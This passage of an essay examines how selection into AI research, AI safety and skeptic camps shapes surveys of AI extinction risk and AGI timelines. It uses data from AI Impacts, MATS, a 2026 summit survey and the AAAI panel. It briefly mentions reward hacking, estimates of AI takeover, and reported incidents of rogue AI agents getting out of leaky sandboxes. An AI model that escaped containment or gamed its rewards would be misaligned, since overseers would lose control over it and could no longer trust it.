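AI Impacts also criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues for choosing whom to invite by a method it calls opaque, apparently not testing for response bias, and apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts is a competitor, and the last criticism would also apply to its own work, since it discarded 23% of the replies in its 2024 round. The reason for discarding replies matters more than the number, and it is reasonable to discard replies from people who should never have been invited.

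Portfolio reports that only 3% of respondents to the University College London survey named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This figure measures something different from the AI Impacts medians, with which people often compare it. The 3% is the share of respondents with a particular main concern, and the 10% median in 2024 is a probability. A researcher could think there is a 10% chance of human extinction and a 95% chance that fake videos will damage elections, and name the videos as her main concern because she expects to see them next year.

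The AI Impacts results show a similar order of concerns. In 2024, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserves substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, but 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The wording of each survey probably pushes the answers in a different direction. People answering an open question mention whatever comes to mind, which may not include long-term risks, whereas a question about the probability of extinction prompts people to consider it even if they might never have raised it themselves.

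### Who becomes an AI author

All of these checks compare people who answered with people who were invited, not AI authors with people who might have become AI authors but didn't. If all 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 had replied, there would have been no response bias, and AI Impacts would have known what AI authors thought. But even if all 28 people in the invented field of believers and doubters had answered a survey, their average would still have been about twice that of equally informed students. A chemist who took one course in machine learning, thought it overrated and went back to the laboratory would not count as a non-respondent, because AI Impacts never invited her.

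*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this kind of selection as a weakness of expert surveys. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited in Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. This gap could be a sign of selection, since people who dislike AI may rarely train to build it, but experts may instead know of benefits that the public has not heard about. Even if everyone surveyed had responded, the response rate would not show which explanation is right.

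In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so the difference seems more likely to come from what they believed before they became researchers, or from what their later colleagues believed, than from evidence about AI.

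Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines probably did not enter AI out of hope or fear about them, so their 5% median suggests that selection on such beliefs did not create the field's extinction risk estimate. But they still chose AI over chemistry or law, and a general confidence in technology could have influenced both that choice and their answers. Seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought extremely bad outcomes were. If a career in AI steadily convinced people that it was safer or more dangerous, senior researchers should differ from junior ones, unless those who changed their minds most had left.

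The accuracy of the forecasts is the hardest evidence to reconcile with simple selection. A field of people who joined because they expected AI to succeed ought to predict success too early. But the 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, and by 2026 it had produced a proof fit for a leading journal. AI authors may be more hopeful than equally informed outsiders and still predict progress too late, if both groups underestimate how fast the technology is moving. Some researchers were in a better position to see that speed, but they are missing from the sample because their companies no longer publish.

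## How people enter and leave AI safety work

AI safety is a far smaller field than AI, and its founders organised it around the belief that AI is dangerous. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, who both treated AGI as a threat to humanity's existence. Given that origin, people who already believe AI is dangerous are almost certainly more likely to enter the field. How much more likely depends on how they get in, because some organisations want recruits who already fear AI and others care mainly about technical skill.

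### Ways in

In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that later became MIRI. Its first aim was to hasten superhuman AI, which he expected to be benevolent, but he changed his mind within a few years. Yudkowsky, now the field's best-known pessimist, therefore did not enter it out of fear, although many who followed him did. His essays on reasoning and AI drew readers to LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. These readers, who call themselves rationalists, provided much of MIRI's staff and support. In practice, people had to believe the risk was high to work at MIRI, since its research had little point for anyone who thought AI would be safe by default.

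People could later do technical safety work without believing that AI could end the world. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned philosophers' worries into five engineering problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those it trained in. Companies want to solve both of these problems whether or not anyone there holds that belief.

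Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, also leads people into AI safety work. Its best-known source of career advice, 80,000 Hours, compares problems by how large, neglected and solvable they are, and has long put AI risk at or near the top. Someone can have reason to follow this advice even if they think the risk is small. A student who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction can multiply that by eight billion people, get 160 million expected deaths, and decide that AI safety is the best use of her career. If she also counts future generations, a 0.1% chance may be enough. This route therefore selects for a moral outlook as much as for a high estimate of extinction risk. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) reports a related criticism, that AI safety's ties to effective altruism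 and rationalism have made the field ideologically uniform and kept outsiders out.

Many students first learn about the field in a university AI safety group. Kairos, a spin-out of the Centre for Effective Altruism, now provides most of the support for these groups. Anyone can turn up to a reading group, whatever they believe. But the readings mostly argue for concern about AI, and students who find them unconvincing have little reason to come back. The regulars are probably more worried on average than the people at the first meeting, even if no one has changed their mind.

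The best-documented training fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. It had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, and it reports that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. MATS tells applicants that the fellowship is for people committed to alignment, security and responsible governance, "not merely a general career in AI", and expects them to know the main accounts of how AI could cause harm. For the autumn 2026 programme, it lists strong motivation to contribute to AI safety as a primary requirement, alongside technical aptitude or research potential. It does not require applicants to accept any particular probability of catastrophe. An early description of its ideal applicant mentioned reducing global catastrophic risks, while a later one refers only to motivation for a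 career in AI safety research.

About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in the summer 2026 round of MATS, and the application form asked them to rank a list of AI risks. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned MATS analysis that looks like an internal document, compares the scores with what happened to the applicants.

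| Applicants, by how well their ranking matched | Average score | Share that at least one group of mentors put on its list |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Third fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants whose risk rankings were in the highest fifth for matching the reference order were four times as likely to reach a mentor's list as those in the lowest fifth. The score does not measure how worried applicants were, since someone could rank the risks in the expected order and think them all unlikely. The figures do not prove that MATS chose people for their beliefs, because a well-informed applicant is likely both to match the reference order and to be good at research. Much of the difference also arose in earlier screening, before mentors saw anyone. A poor match did not rule applicants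 out, as about 17 of the roughly 190 people on the mentors' lists came from the lowest fifth. Past involvement in AI safety hardly mattered. In random pairs of one listed and one unlisted applicant, the listed one had the better-matching ranking about 65% of the time and the longer record of safety courses and programmes about 53% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

In 2023 MATS accepted as a real concern the criticism that programmes like it were adding too many naive or deferential people to the field. The 2026 analysis mentions a memo making the opposite complaint, that MATS should filter harder for commitment to safety. Some former fellows recall that people seriously worried about extinction were a minority of their cohort. Such worry is therefore a reason to apply to MATS and probably an advantage, but plenty of fellows get in without much of it.

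Grantmakers fund much of AI safety work. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. A grant depends on whether the funder thinks the project matters, not on the applicant's own risk estimate, but funders who fear a catastrophe will mostly pay for work on preventing one. A researcher who concludes during a year-long grant that the danger is small has less to propose for the next one. Open Philanthropy pushed against this in 2023 by running a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and several prizes went to essays arguing for less worry.

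### What safety researchers estimate

Famous estimates of AI risk are a poor guide to views in the field. In *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, Kidd, who co-directs MATS, presents a well-known list of them. Most are above the 9% he takes from prediction platforms, and he concedes that people may be on the list because their estimates are high. Surveys of safety researchers avoid that problem but have other flaws.

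In an early survey in May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people at six organisations, plus some who had recently left OpenAI (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been. The median answers from the 44 who replied were 20% for this happening because of too little technical safety research and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The questions also covered pleasant futures that could have been far better, so the answers are not extinction risk estimates in the usual sense. One respondent gave about 2% to both questions and another gave 98% and 96%.

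In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his first survey question. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy research, 11 (58%) gave it more than a 10% chance. He suspected that the field had changed since 2017, but conceded that the result cast some doubt on his original guess. If the field had changed, newcomers had made it less worried as it grew. If it hadn't, Bensinger, a member of its most pessimistic organisation, had overestimated how many colleagues shared his fears.

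A survey from August 2020 gave a lower figure. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) invited 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, and 75 answered. The respondents' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The question was broader than Bensinger's because it did not tie the catastrophe to one cause, so the same people should have given a higher number. Part of the difference must come from wording or from who replied. Some respondents may also have held back. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one participant in the 2020 survey recalls feeling uneasy that giving genuine probabilities might make the community seem weird, but giving them anyway.

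A survey's reward can also bias who responds. In 2024 the software company AE Studio opened an anonymous survey to anyone who worked on alignment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) used data from about 125 people. AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers* offered a donation to alignment organisations for each completed form, and this and related surveys raised about $10,000. Such a reward appeals most to people who already think those organisations do good work. Even so, the survey's team noted in an online exchange with MATS that the alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years, so very short timelines had not brought most of them into the field.

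The newest figures come from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (February 2026), which covers 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half answered between 14% and 50%, and nobody gave less than 5%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

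| Survey | Answers | Median risk estimate | Who was missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 of 135 | 10% | Staff of AI companies, none of which appears among the organisations listed |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | 20% and 30% | Academics outside two institutes, and DeepMind staff, since nobody gave it as their employer |
| Berg and colleagues, spring 2024 | About 125, open to all | Not comparable | People who saw no value in a donation to alignment groups |
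| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | AI ethicists, and much of academic machine learning |

One commenter on the summit results objected that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by its central figures and then polled them. The commenter guessed that this cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the group leaned towards the cluster but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. Another commenter listed camps outside the cluster, including MIRI, academic machine learning and Pause AI campaigners. MIRI's members would probably have raised the median and the academics lowered it, so the guest list makes the 25% median unreliable, but it is unclear whether the figure is too high or too low.

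AI ethicists are the group most clearly missing. People who worry about the harms AI does now, and doubt that AGI is near, tend to call themselves ethicists and go to other conferences. In 2026, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people, including some ethicists, recruited mainly through the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI's conference. If we count only the 32 technical researchers and a handful of the 25 people in governance, fewer than half mainly did the kind of technical or governance work common at the summit. Most (71%) worked in universities. The questionnaire covered respondents' backgrounds, methods, views of sample scenarios and obstacles, but not the probability of extinction. Nobody has published a risk estimate for the wider field.

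The summit's 25% also covers outcomes that some respondents would not call catastrophes. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might leave a future of some value. Commenting on the results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agrees with a colleague who thinks a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies about a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that period.

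How deeply people are involved in the field does not fully explain their estimates. The median at the summit was higher than the 10% among AI authors in AI Impacts' December 2024 round, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety concepts. But the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed arrived more worried than the field's leaders, though the two groups answered differently worded questions. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction may be more strongly selected for worry than people who choose a career in preventing it.

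### When moderates leave

Departures can change a group's average opinion even if nobody joins and nobody changes their mind. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, used this to explain why some cults seem more fervent after a prophecy fails. He suggested that the least convinced members leave first, whereas the usual explanation is that members who have given up everything for a belief cannot bear to admit a mistake. The members who leave had been restraining the rest, and without them discussion runs between the fanatics and the slightly less fanatical. The group's average view becomes more extreme, and its mildest remaining member becomes the new outlier. He compared this to a gas that cools as its fastest atoms escape.

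*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* uses anecdotes to argue that groups grow more extreme when their moderate members leave. One describes a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to transcend human limits, where a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left or fell silent. The main case, a flying-saucer group of 1954, has weakened since Thomas Kelly argued in 2025, from newly opened archives, that the group broke up and its leader recanted. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) examines a rival explanation, group polarization, which is the tendency of people who discuss a question together to end up with more extreme versions of what they already thought. A safety organisation could grow more pessimistic this way with its staff unchanged.

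Departures can make an organisation's staff more or less worried about AI risk, depending on the employer. The most worried staff are the most likely to quit an AI company in protest, which leaves the remaining staff less worried on average. In an organisation that studies AI risk, the least worried have the weakest reason to stay, so departures may have the opposite effect.

In 2020–21, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021, intending to put more weight on safety. Average concern about safety fell at OpenAI, and the more concerned researchers became concentrated at Anthropic. The departures probably did not lengthen OpenAI's timelines, because Anthropic's founders were among the firmest believers that larger models would keep getting better.

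In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team they had led, which worked on how to control AI smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo had left that spring because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. In August he told *Fortune* that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

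Suppose the 14 who left averaged 40% and the 16 who stayed averaged 20%. Their departure would have lowered the group's average from 29% to 20%. In a company of 1,500 people averaging 15%, the same 14 departures would lower the average by only a quarter of a point. Because a company's safety staff is a small group, departures can noticeably change the answer an outsider gets when asking them how worried they are.

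**Epoch AI, 2025.** Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, and many people worried about AI risk rely on its data. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI and aims to automate all work. Erdil and Besiroglu had longer timelines than most people in AI safety, and all three were more comfortable with speeding AI up. After they left, Epoch's staff was more worried on average and probably had shorter timelines. This case fits Yudkowsky's argument best, although the three left to start a business and there is no sign that colleagues drove them out.

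Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Another employee resigned that September over the AI industry's race. The two departures lowered the average level of concern at Anthropic only slightly, because the company is large. They may matter more if they prompt colleagues with the same doubts to leave.

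Most of these moves happened inside the AI safety field. When Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, this changed the average view at the two companies but not across the field. Yudkowsky's mechanism would make the whole field more extreme only if moderates left it altogether, and there is little evidence on how often they do. MATS identified only three former fellows whose work it classed as AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. But MATS (2026) warns that its alumni survey is opt-in and leans towards engaged and successful alumni, so it probably misses fellows who stopped worrying and left.

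### Staying without much fear

Many of the people surveyed are not especially frightened. Eight of Bensinger's 19 researchers gave 10% or less on his first question, and a quarter of the summit's attendees gave 14% or less. A 10% chance of losing human control of the future is still alarming, and by the 80,000 Hours style of reasoning, it is more than enough to justify a career. But ordinary AI authors also gave a median of 10% in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, so a high estimate can't be what separates these people from the rest of AI.

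Some people enter AI safety for the work or the money. MATS offers $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel for its programme starting in January 2027, which is attractive to students whatever they think about the risk of extinction. One summit respondent described most AI safety fellowships as internship programmes for the AI companies. Attendees broadly agreed that the field is short of talent rather than money, and employers who are short of good researchers are less able to reject one for being unworried about AI risk.

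Others became less convinced that AI would cause a catastrophe but stayed in the field. Alex Turner's doctoral research included theorems on why many kinds of capable agent would tend to seek power, a central step in arguments that AI will be catastrophic. In 2024 he argued that many of the standard arguments for AI extinction risk are wrong, but he kept working on alignment at Google DeepMind. This is one case, and nobody has followed a group of safety researchers over time to count how many moved each way.

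The field has also become broad enough that a researcher who stops believing an AI will escape human control can move to the politics of AI and still count as a safety researcher in the next survey. At the summit, 73% of respondents wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI from seizing power for itself, almost entirely because of attendees who expected AGI after 2032. Only 15% chose technical safety research as one of the three areas most in need of significantly more resources.

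## Where people who doubt AI go

Skeptics doubt different things about AI. Some think it will change society slowly, or not very much. Some expect AGI, but not from *large language models*, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text. Others expect powerful AI but see little chance that it will threaten humanity's survival. Many people who work on AI's harms think surveillance, discrimination and fraud deserve more attention than extinction. These doubts lead to different careers, so AI research and AI safety are missing different kinds of skeptics.

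| What they doubt | Examples | Where such people tend to work | Where they are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will matter very much, or very soon | Daron Acemoglu, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Economics, policy, and professions with no link to AI | AGI companies and AI safety |
| Language models lead to AGI | Yann LeCun, François Chollet, Richard Sutton | Universities and start-ups with rival methods | Companies that sell language models |
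| AI could end humanity | LeCun, David Thorstad | AI capabilities work, philosophy | AI safety |
| Extinction should be the priority | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru | AI ethics, linguistics, law | AI safety and AGI companies |

One person can hold several of these doubts, and none of them implies the others. LeCun appears twice in the table, yet he has spent his career trying to build machines as intelligent as people.

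### Economists, linguists and ethicists

Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, estimated that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks he expected AI to do profitably by the typical saving on each. The savings came from experiments with early tools, so the estimate could be far too low if the tools get much better. His doubt is on record because he studies growth, and economists consider a forecast of small effects worth publishing. An economist who thought AI too unimportant to study would not have published an estimate.

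Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and changing how people and organisations operate, which is slow. They expect the largest effects to take decades because institutions such as hospitals and courts change slowly however quickly the models improve. Both men study AI for a living, so their skepticism has not kept them out of the wider field. But someone with their views has little reason to join a company racing to build AGI or a nonprofit founded to prevent an AI takeover.

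Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text learns the form of language without its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. It can keep up small talk, but when one of them asks for help fighting off a bear, it doesn't know what a bear is. In 2021 Bender and Gebru published a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team but lost her job in a dispute over the paper before it came out. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She then founded a research institute. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, also left Google for the institute and later wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Bender.

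Some of these critics work at institutions such as the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that treats AGI as a "mythology" and criticises the US government for helping American companies in the race to build it. These critics' main objection is that talk of extinction distracts regulators from what companies do today. This objection doesn't depend on a forecast, and someone who believes AGI will arrive by 2030 could share it.

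The split between ethicists and safety researchers also has a history inside AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 24 experienced researchers to assess the state of the field. According to their report, AAAI (2025), AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters" of disappointment. Many who worked on machine learning even avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence", and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the speculation. Academic researchers were more comfortable with people who studied immediate harms, and this group built its own conferences on fairness and ethics. For years, writers on AGI were therefore mostly people who didn't mind speculating. Cautious researchers may have stayed silent out of professional habit as much as disagreement.

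### Rivals who still want to build AGI

LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, where he founded its AI research laboratory. In 2025 he said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", meaning by making language models larger (Fortune, 2025). He left at the end of that year to start AMI Labs, which works on *world models*. World models learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions, so that a system can plan.

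As he was leaving Meta, Yann LeCun told an interviewer that the company's new AI recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", according to The Decoder. He also suspected that many people there would prefer him to stop telling the world that large language models were a dead end. His exit left Meta's staff more confident in language models on average, and his new company, AMI Labs, presumably attracts people who agree with him.

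LeCun has also tried to influence where other researchers go. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes a talk he gave in Paris that ended with recommendations to researchers, including "Don't Work on LLMs". Students who follow this advice leave the pool that language-model companies hire from, so a later survey of those companies' staff will find more confidence in LLMs than it would have if those students had joined.

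Chollet, who created the software library Keras, left Google in late 2024 and co-founded a company called Ndea. He wants to combine neural networks with *program synthesis*, in which a system writes small programs to solve problems it has not seen before. In 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five, or around 2030. The median forecast among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 was 2033. Definitions of AGI differ, but Chollet, one of the best-known critics of language models, seems to have expected it sooner than most of those leaders.

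Sutton helped found *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. He thinks machines will have to learn from their own experience and that imitating human text is the wrong starting point. He has estimated a 25% chance that people will understand intelligence by 2030. In a 2023 talk, he argued that people should accept AI as humanity's successor, so in a survey on extinction risk he might give a high probability of machines taking over and a low probability that this would be bad.

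Jeff Hawkins of Numenta, another critic of language models, has called a machine that thinks like a person "a matter of a few years, optimistically". LeCun is more guarded, saying that five to ten years would require everything to go well, which it almost certainly won't. The four men all favour different routes to AGI, so at least three are probably wrong about the best one, unless the best route is a mixture. We would expect this from Van den Steen's result, since people tend to overrate the approach they chose.

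The same selection makes their shared criticism of language models weaker evidence than the same criticism from four experts picked at random. Each of them works on a rival method, and a researcher who thought language models were sufficient would have had little reason to do so. Their technical arguments still need an answer.

### The AAAI survey on scaling

Doubt about current methods is common well beyond these few people. AAAI surveyed its community while its panel worked on the report, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and received 475 responses. Of those who answered the question about scaling, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

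The question covered every current approach to AI, but TechSpot described it as being about adding computing power and data to current AI models, and other accounts applied the result to language models alone. Someone who thought world models needed only more data should have answered "likely". The question also didn't ask when AGI would arrive. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 reached an overlapping group of researchers, because it invites people who publish at AAAI's conference, among others, and its respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. A researcher could doubt that scaling current approaches will produce AGI and still give those odds if she expects someone to find the missing ideas within twenty years.

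"Unlikely" is also a vague word. If the 76% meant a 15% probability and everyone else meant 60%, the average would be about 26%, which is a large chance of success for a technology this important.

The sample leans towards academics, who made up 67% of respondents, while 19% worked in corporate research. It probably also leans towards older methods, since 62% said symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. People with that view are likely to doubt that larger neural networks will be enough. They may be right, since they know what symbolic methods can guarantee, but the staff of language-model companies would surely answer differently.

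The questions on each topic were also optional. About 55% of respondents answered those on reasoning and 31% answered those on *embodied AI*, which concerns robots and other systems that act in the physical world. Three quarters of those who answered the embodied AI questions thought embodiment was important to AI's future, but AAAI warns that these respondents had selected themselves. The same caution applies to the questions on AGI. Even if doubters were twice as likely as others to answer the AGI questions, their true share would still be 61%. They would have to be more than three times as likely to answer for it to fall below half, so a majority of this community probably did doubt that scaling was enough.

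However, 70% of respondents opposed a pause in AGI research, according to The Decoder. Researchers who doubt today's methods often stay in AI to pursue their own. The survey came before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Arguments that nobody writes down

A neuroscientist might hear the case for AI risk at dinner, decide that no network of artificial neurons will do what a brain does, and go back to her laboratory. Her objection as stated at dinner would be weak, and someone who works on AI risk would have an answer ready. A careful version would take her months to write, and she would see no reason to spend that long on a subject she considers silly.

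People like her affect which arguments circulate as well as who works in the field. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere of the forecasting team Samotsvety observes that a small and intelligent community has spent years producing convincing arguments about AGI, while no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against them. One of his teammates compared this to Christian theology, where full-time defenders of the faith outnumber its full-time critics and so have an answer to every common objection. A fair-minded reader will find the defenders more impressive whether or not God exists. The teammate thought that if someone could force the people who "bounce off" AI risk to work on their objections for years, their case might become much more competitive.

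Suppose there are ten good arguments that AI will be catastrophic and ten equally good arguments that it won't, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction. A reader who starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe and hears all twenty should stay at 10%. But if full-time researchers have found eight of the arguments for catastrophe and casual critics have found only two against, she hears six more arguments for catastrophe than against, which multiplies her odds by about 11. Her probability rises from 10% to 56%, even though she weighed each argument correctly.

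Discussion with newcomers can produce the same error. Some people who are very worried about AI have told Sempere that each newcomer has a different reason for rejecting their argument, and that they can persuade almost anyone by answering that person's objection. Sempere thinks this should worry them, because someone who knows the whole case can win ten conversations with people who have one objection each and never have to answer all ten objections at once.

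Sempere's teammate raised a serious problem with this reasoning. Defenders of evolution once compiled long lists of answers to creationists, and the defenders were right. Any new and correct theory will also have devoted supporters and casual critics for a while. The uneven effort is a reason to discount the impression that one side wins every debate, but it doesn't show which side is right. Critics of AI risk have also put in plenty of effort, though much of it has been at the level of a newspaper column.

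Some people in the AI risk community have looked for opposing arguments. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) lists published arguments that known techniques won't reach human-level AI without "qualitatively new ideas". Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest paid for essays that challenged its views. These projects miss arguments that doubters never wrote down, though the prize money may have persuaded a few to write. Even when objections are published, readers often learn of them from people who reject them. In 2015 Muehlhauser kept a list of replies to named critics, with a label for each critic's supposed mistake. The philosopher John Searle appeared under "consciousness confusion" and the psychologist Steven Pinker under "malevolence confusion".

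People in ordinary academic jobs sometimes do the missing work. David Thorstad, a philosopher, took a post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2020 and has said that he came to the subject mostly because it was a job. He now teaches at Vanderbilt University and writes a blog that criticises the case for focusing on the far future. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, he discusses ways people overrate that case, including by neglecting *background risk*, the danger from everything else. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 11%, and removing this century's risk raises it only to about 13%. Work on AI risk therefore has a huge payoff only if the danger will soon pass. Few people would have worked out that argument without being paid to.

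Sempere puts the chance that advanced, power-seeking AI will be possible and affordable to build by 2070 at about 40%, and the chance of doom at about 10%, which matches the median estimate among AI authors in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. He still considers the risk important, and directs his criticism at people who put it at 70% or 80%. He concedes that he is arguing largely against ideas he absorbed around MIRI and its allies between 2016 and 2019, and that perhaps nobody holds them any longer.

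### Arguments that people withhold

Some people who fear AI claim that another filter works in the opposite direction. Suppose a researcher believes dangerous AI is much easier to build than most people think, because it requires solving only two problems, and she can describe both. Publishing her argument would raise readers' estimates of the risk, but it would also reveal how to build it. If she is careful, she will not publish it. The public case for short timelines and a high risk of extinction would then look weaker than the private one.

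MIRI acted on this concern in 2018, when it announced that it would stop publishing most of its new research by default, partly for fear of speeding up AI. But outsiders can't check unpublished arguments, so the claim that they exist can support any conclusion. The concern also applies to only part of the case for AI danger. People freely publish arguments that AI would resist control or that companies will cut corners, since these don't give anyone instructions. Commercial secrecy hides evidence in both directions, because a company has as much reason to conceal a disappointing training run as a successful technique. Readers who raise their estimate of the danger to account for secret arguments should therefore also allow for disappointing results that companies haven't disclosed.

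### Prominent skeptics as a selected group

Journalists and podcast hosts who want an AI skeptic look for someone famous, articulate and certain. In October 2026, Yann LeCun had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A professor who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and expects AGI around 2060 is much less likely to get a headline, though there may be many more skeptics like her than like LeCun. Famous skeptics therefore tell us little about how strongly the average skeptic disagrees.

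People who doubt AI have interests too. LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that the industry's bet on language models was "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). The same account reported that his company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion, and it gains if investors lose faith in language models. Critics with books to sell also gain from attention. These interests don't make the skeptics wrong, but skeptics object to company leaders' predictions of AGI on the same grounds.

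LeCun explains his opponents' beliefs by selection. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he linked the industry's fear of catastrophe to effective altruism and to "an enormous superiority complex", according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026) reports that two weeks later LeCun called the movement "super toxic" and blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky *sandboxes*, the isolated environments meant to contain them. Engineers can check whether leaky sandboxes caused the incidents, but the explanation about effective altruism would fit equally well whether the danger was real or imaginary.

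Changes of mind also affect who remains a skeptic. When Hinton decided that AI smarter than people might be close, he went from being an example of a researcher with long timelines to being the most quoted person on the other side. Today's prominent skeptics are the ones whom the last few years of progress failed to persuade. Some have good reasons, and others would not have changed their minds whatever happened. Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, the best-known critics of symbolic AI, were also unusual, since nobody recorded what most of the people who quietly lost interest in the 1970s thought.

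Whether someone counts as an AI skeptic depends on who is judging. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling, but he still regarded AI safety and governance as high priorities. One of Sempere's teammates noted that the AI risk community places Garfinkel at its skeptical end even though he thinks AI is a very big deal, and took this as a sign of how far the community's discussion had moved from what most educated people believe.

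## Panels of domain experts and superforecasters

Most people who doubt AI risk never spend months studying it, because they have nothing to gain. A forecasting tournament can give them a reason. In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with prizes for those who explained their estimates well.

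### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. To find experts, the organisers wrote to organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts compared their publications and work histories, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers chose 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI.

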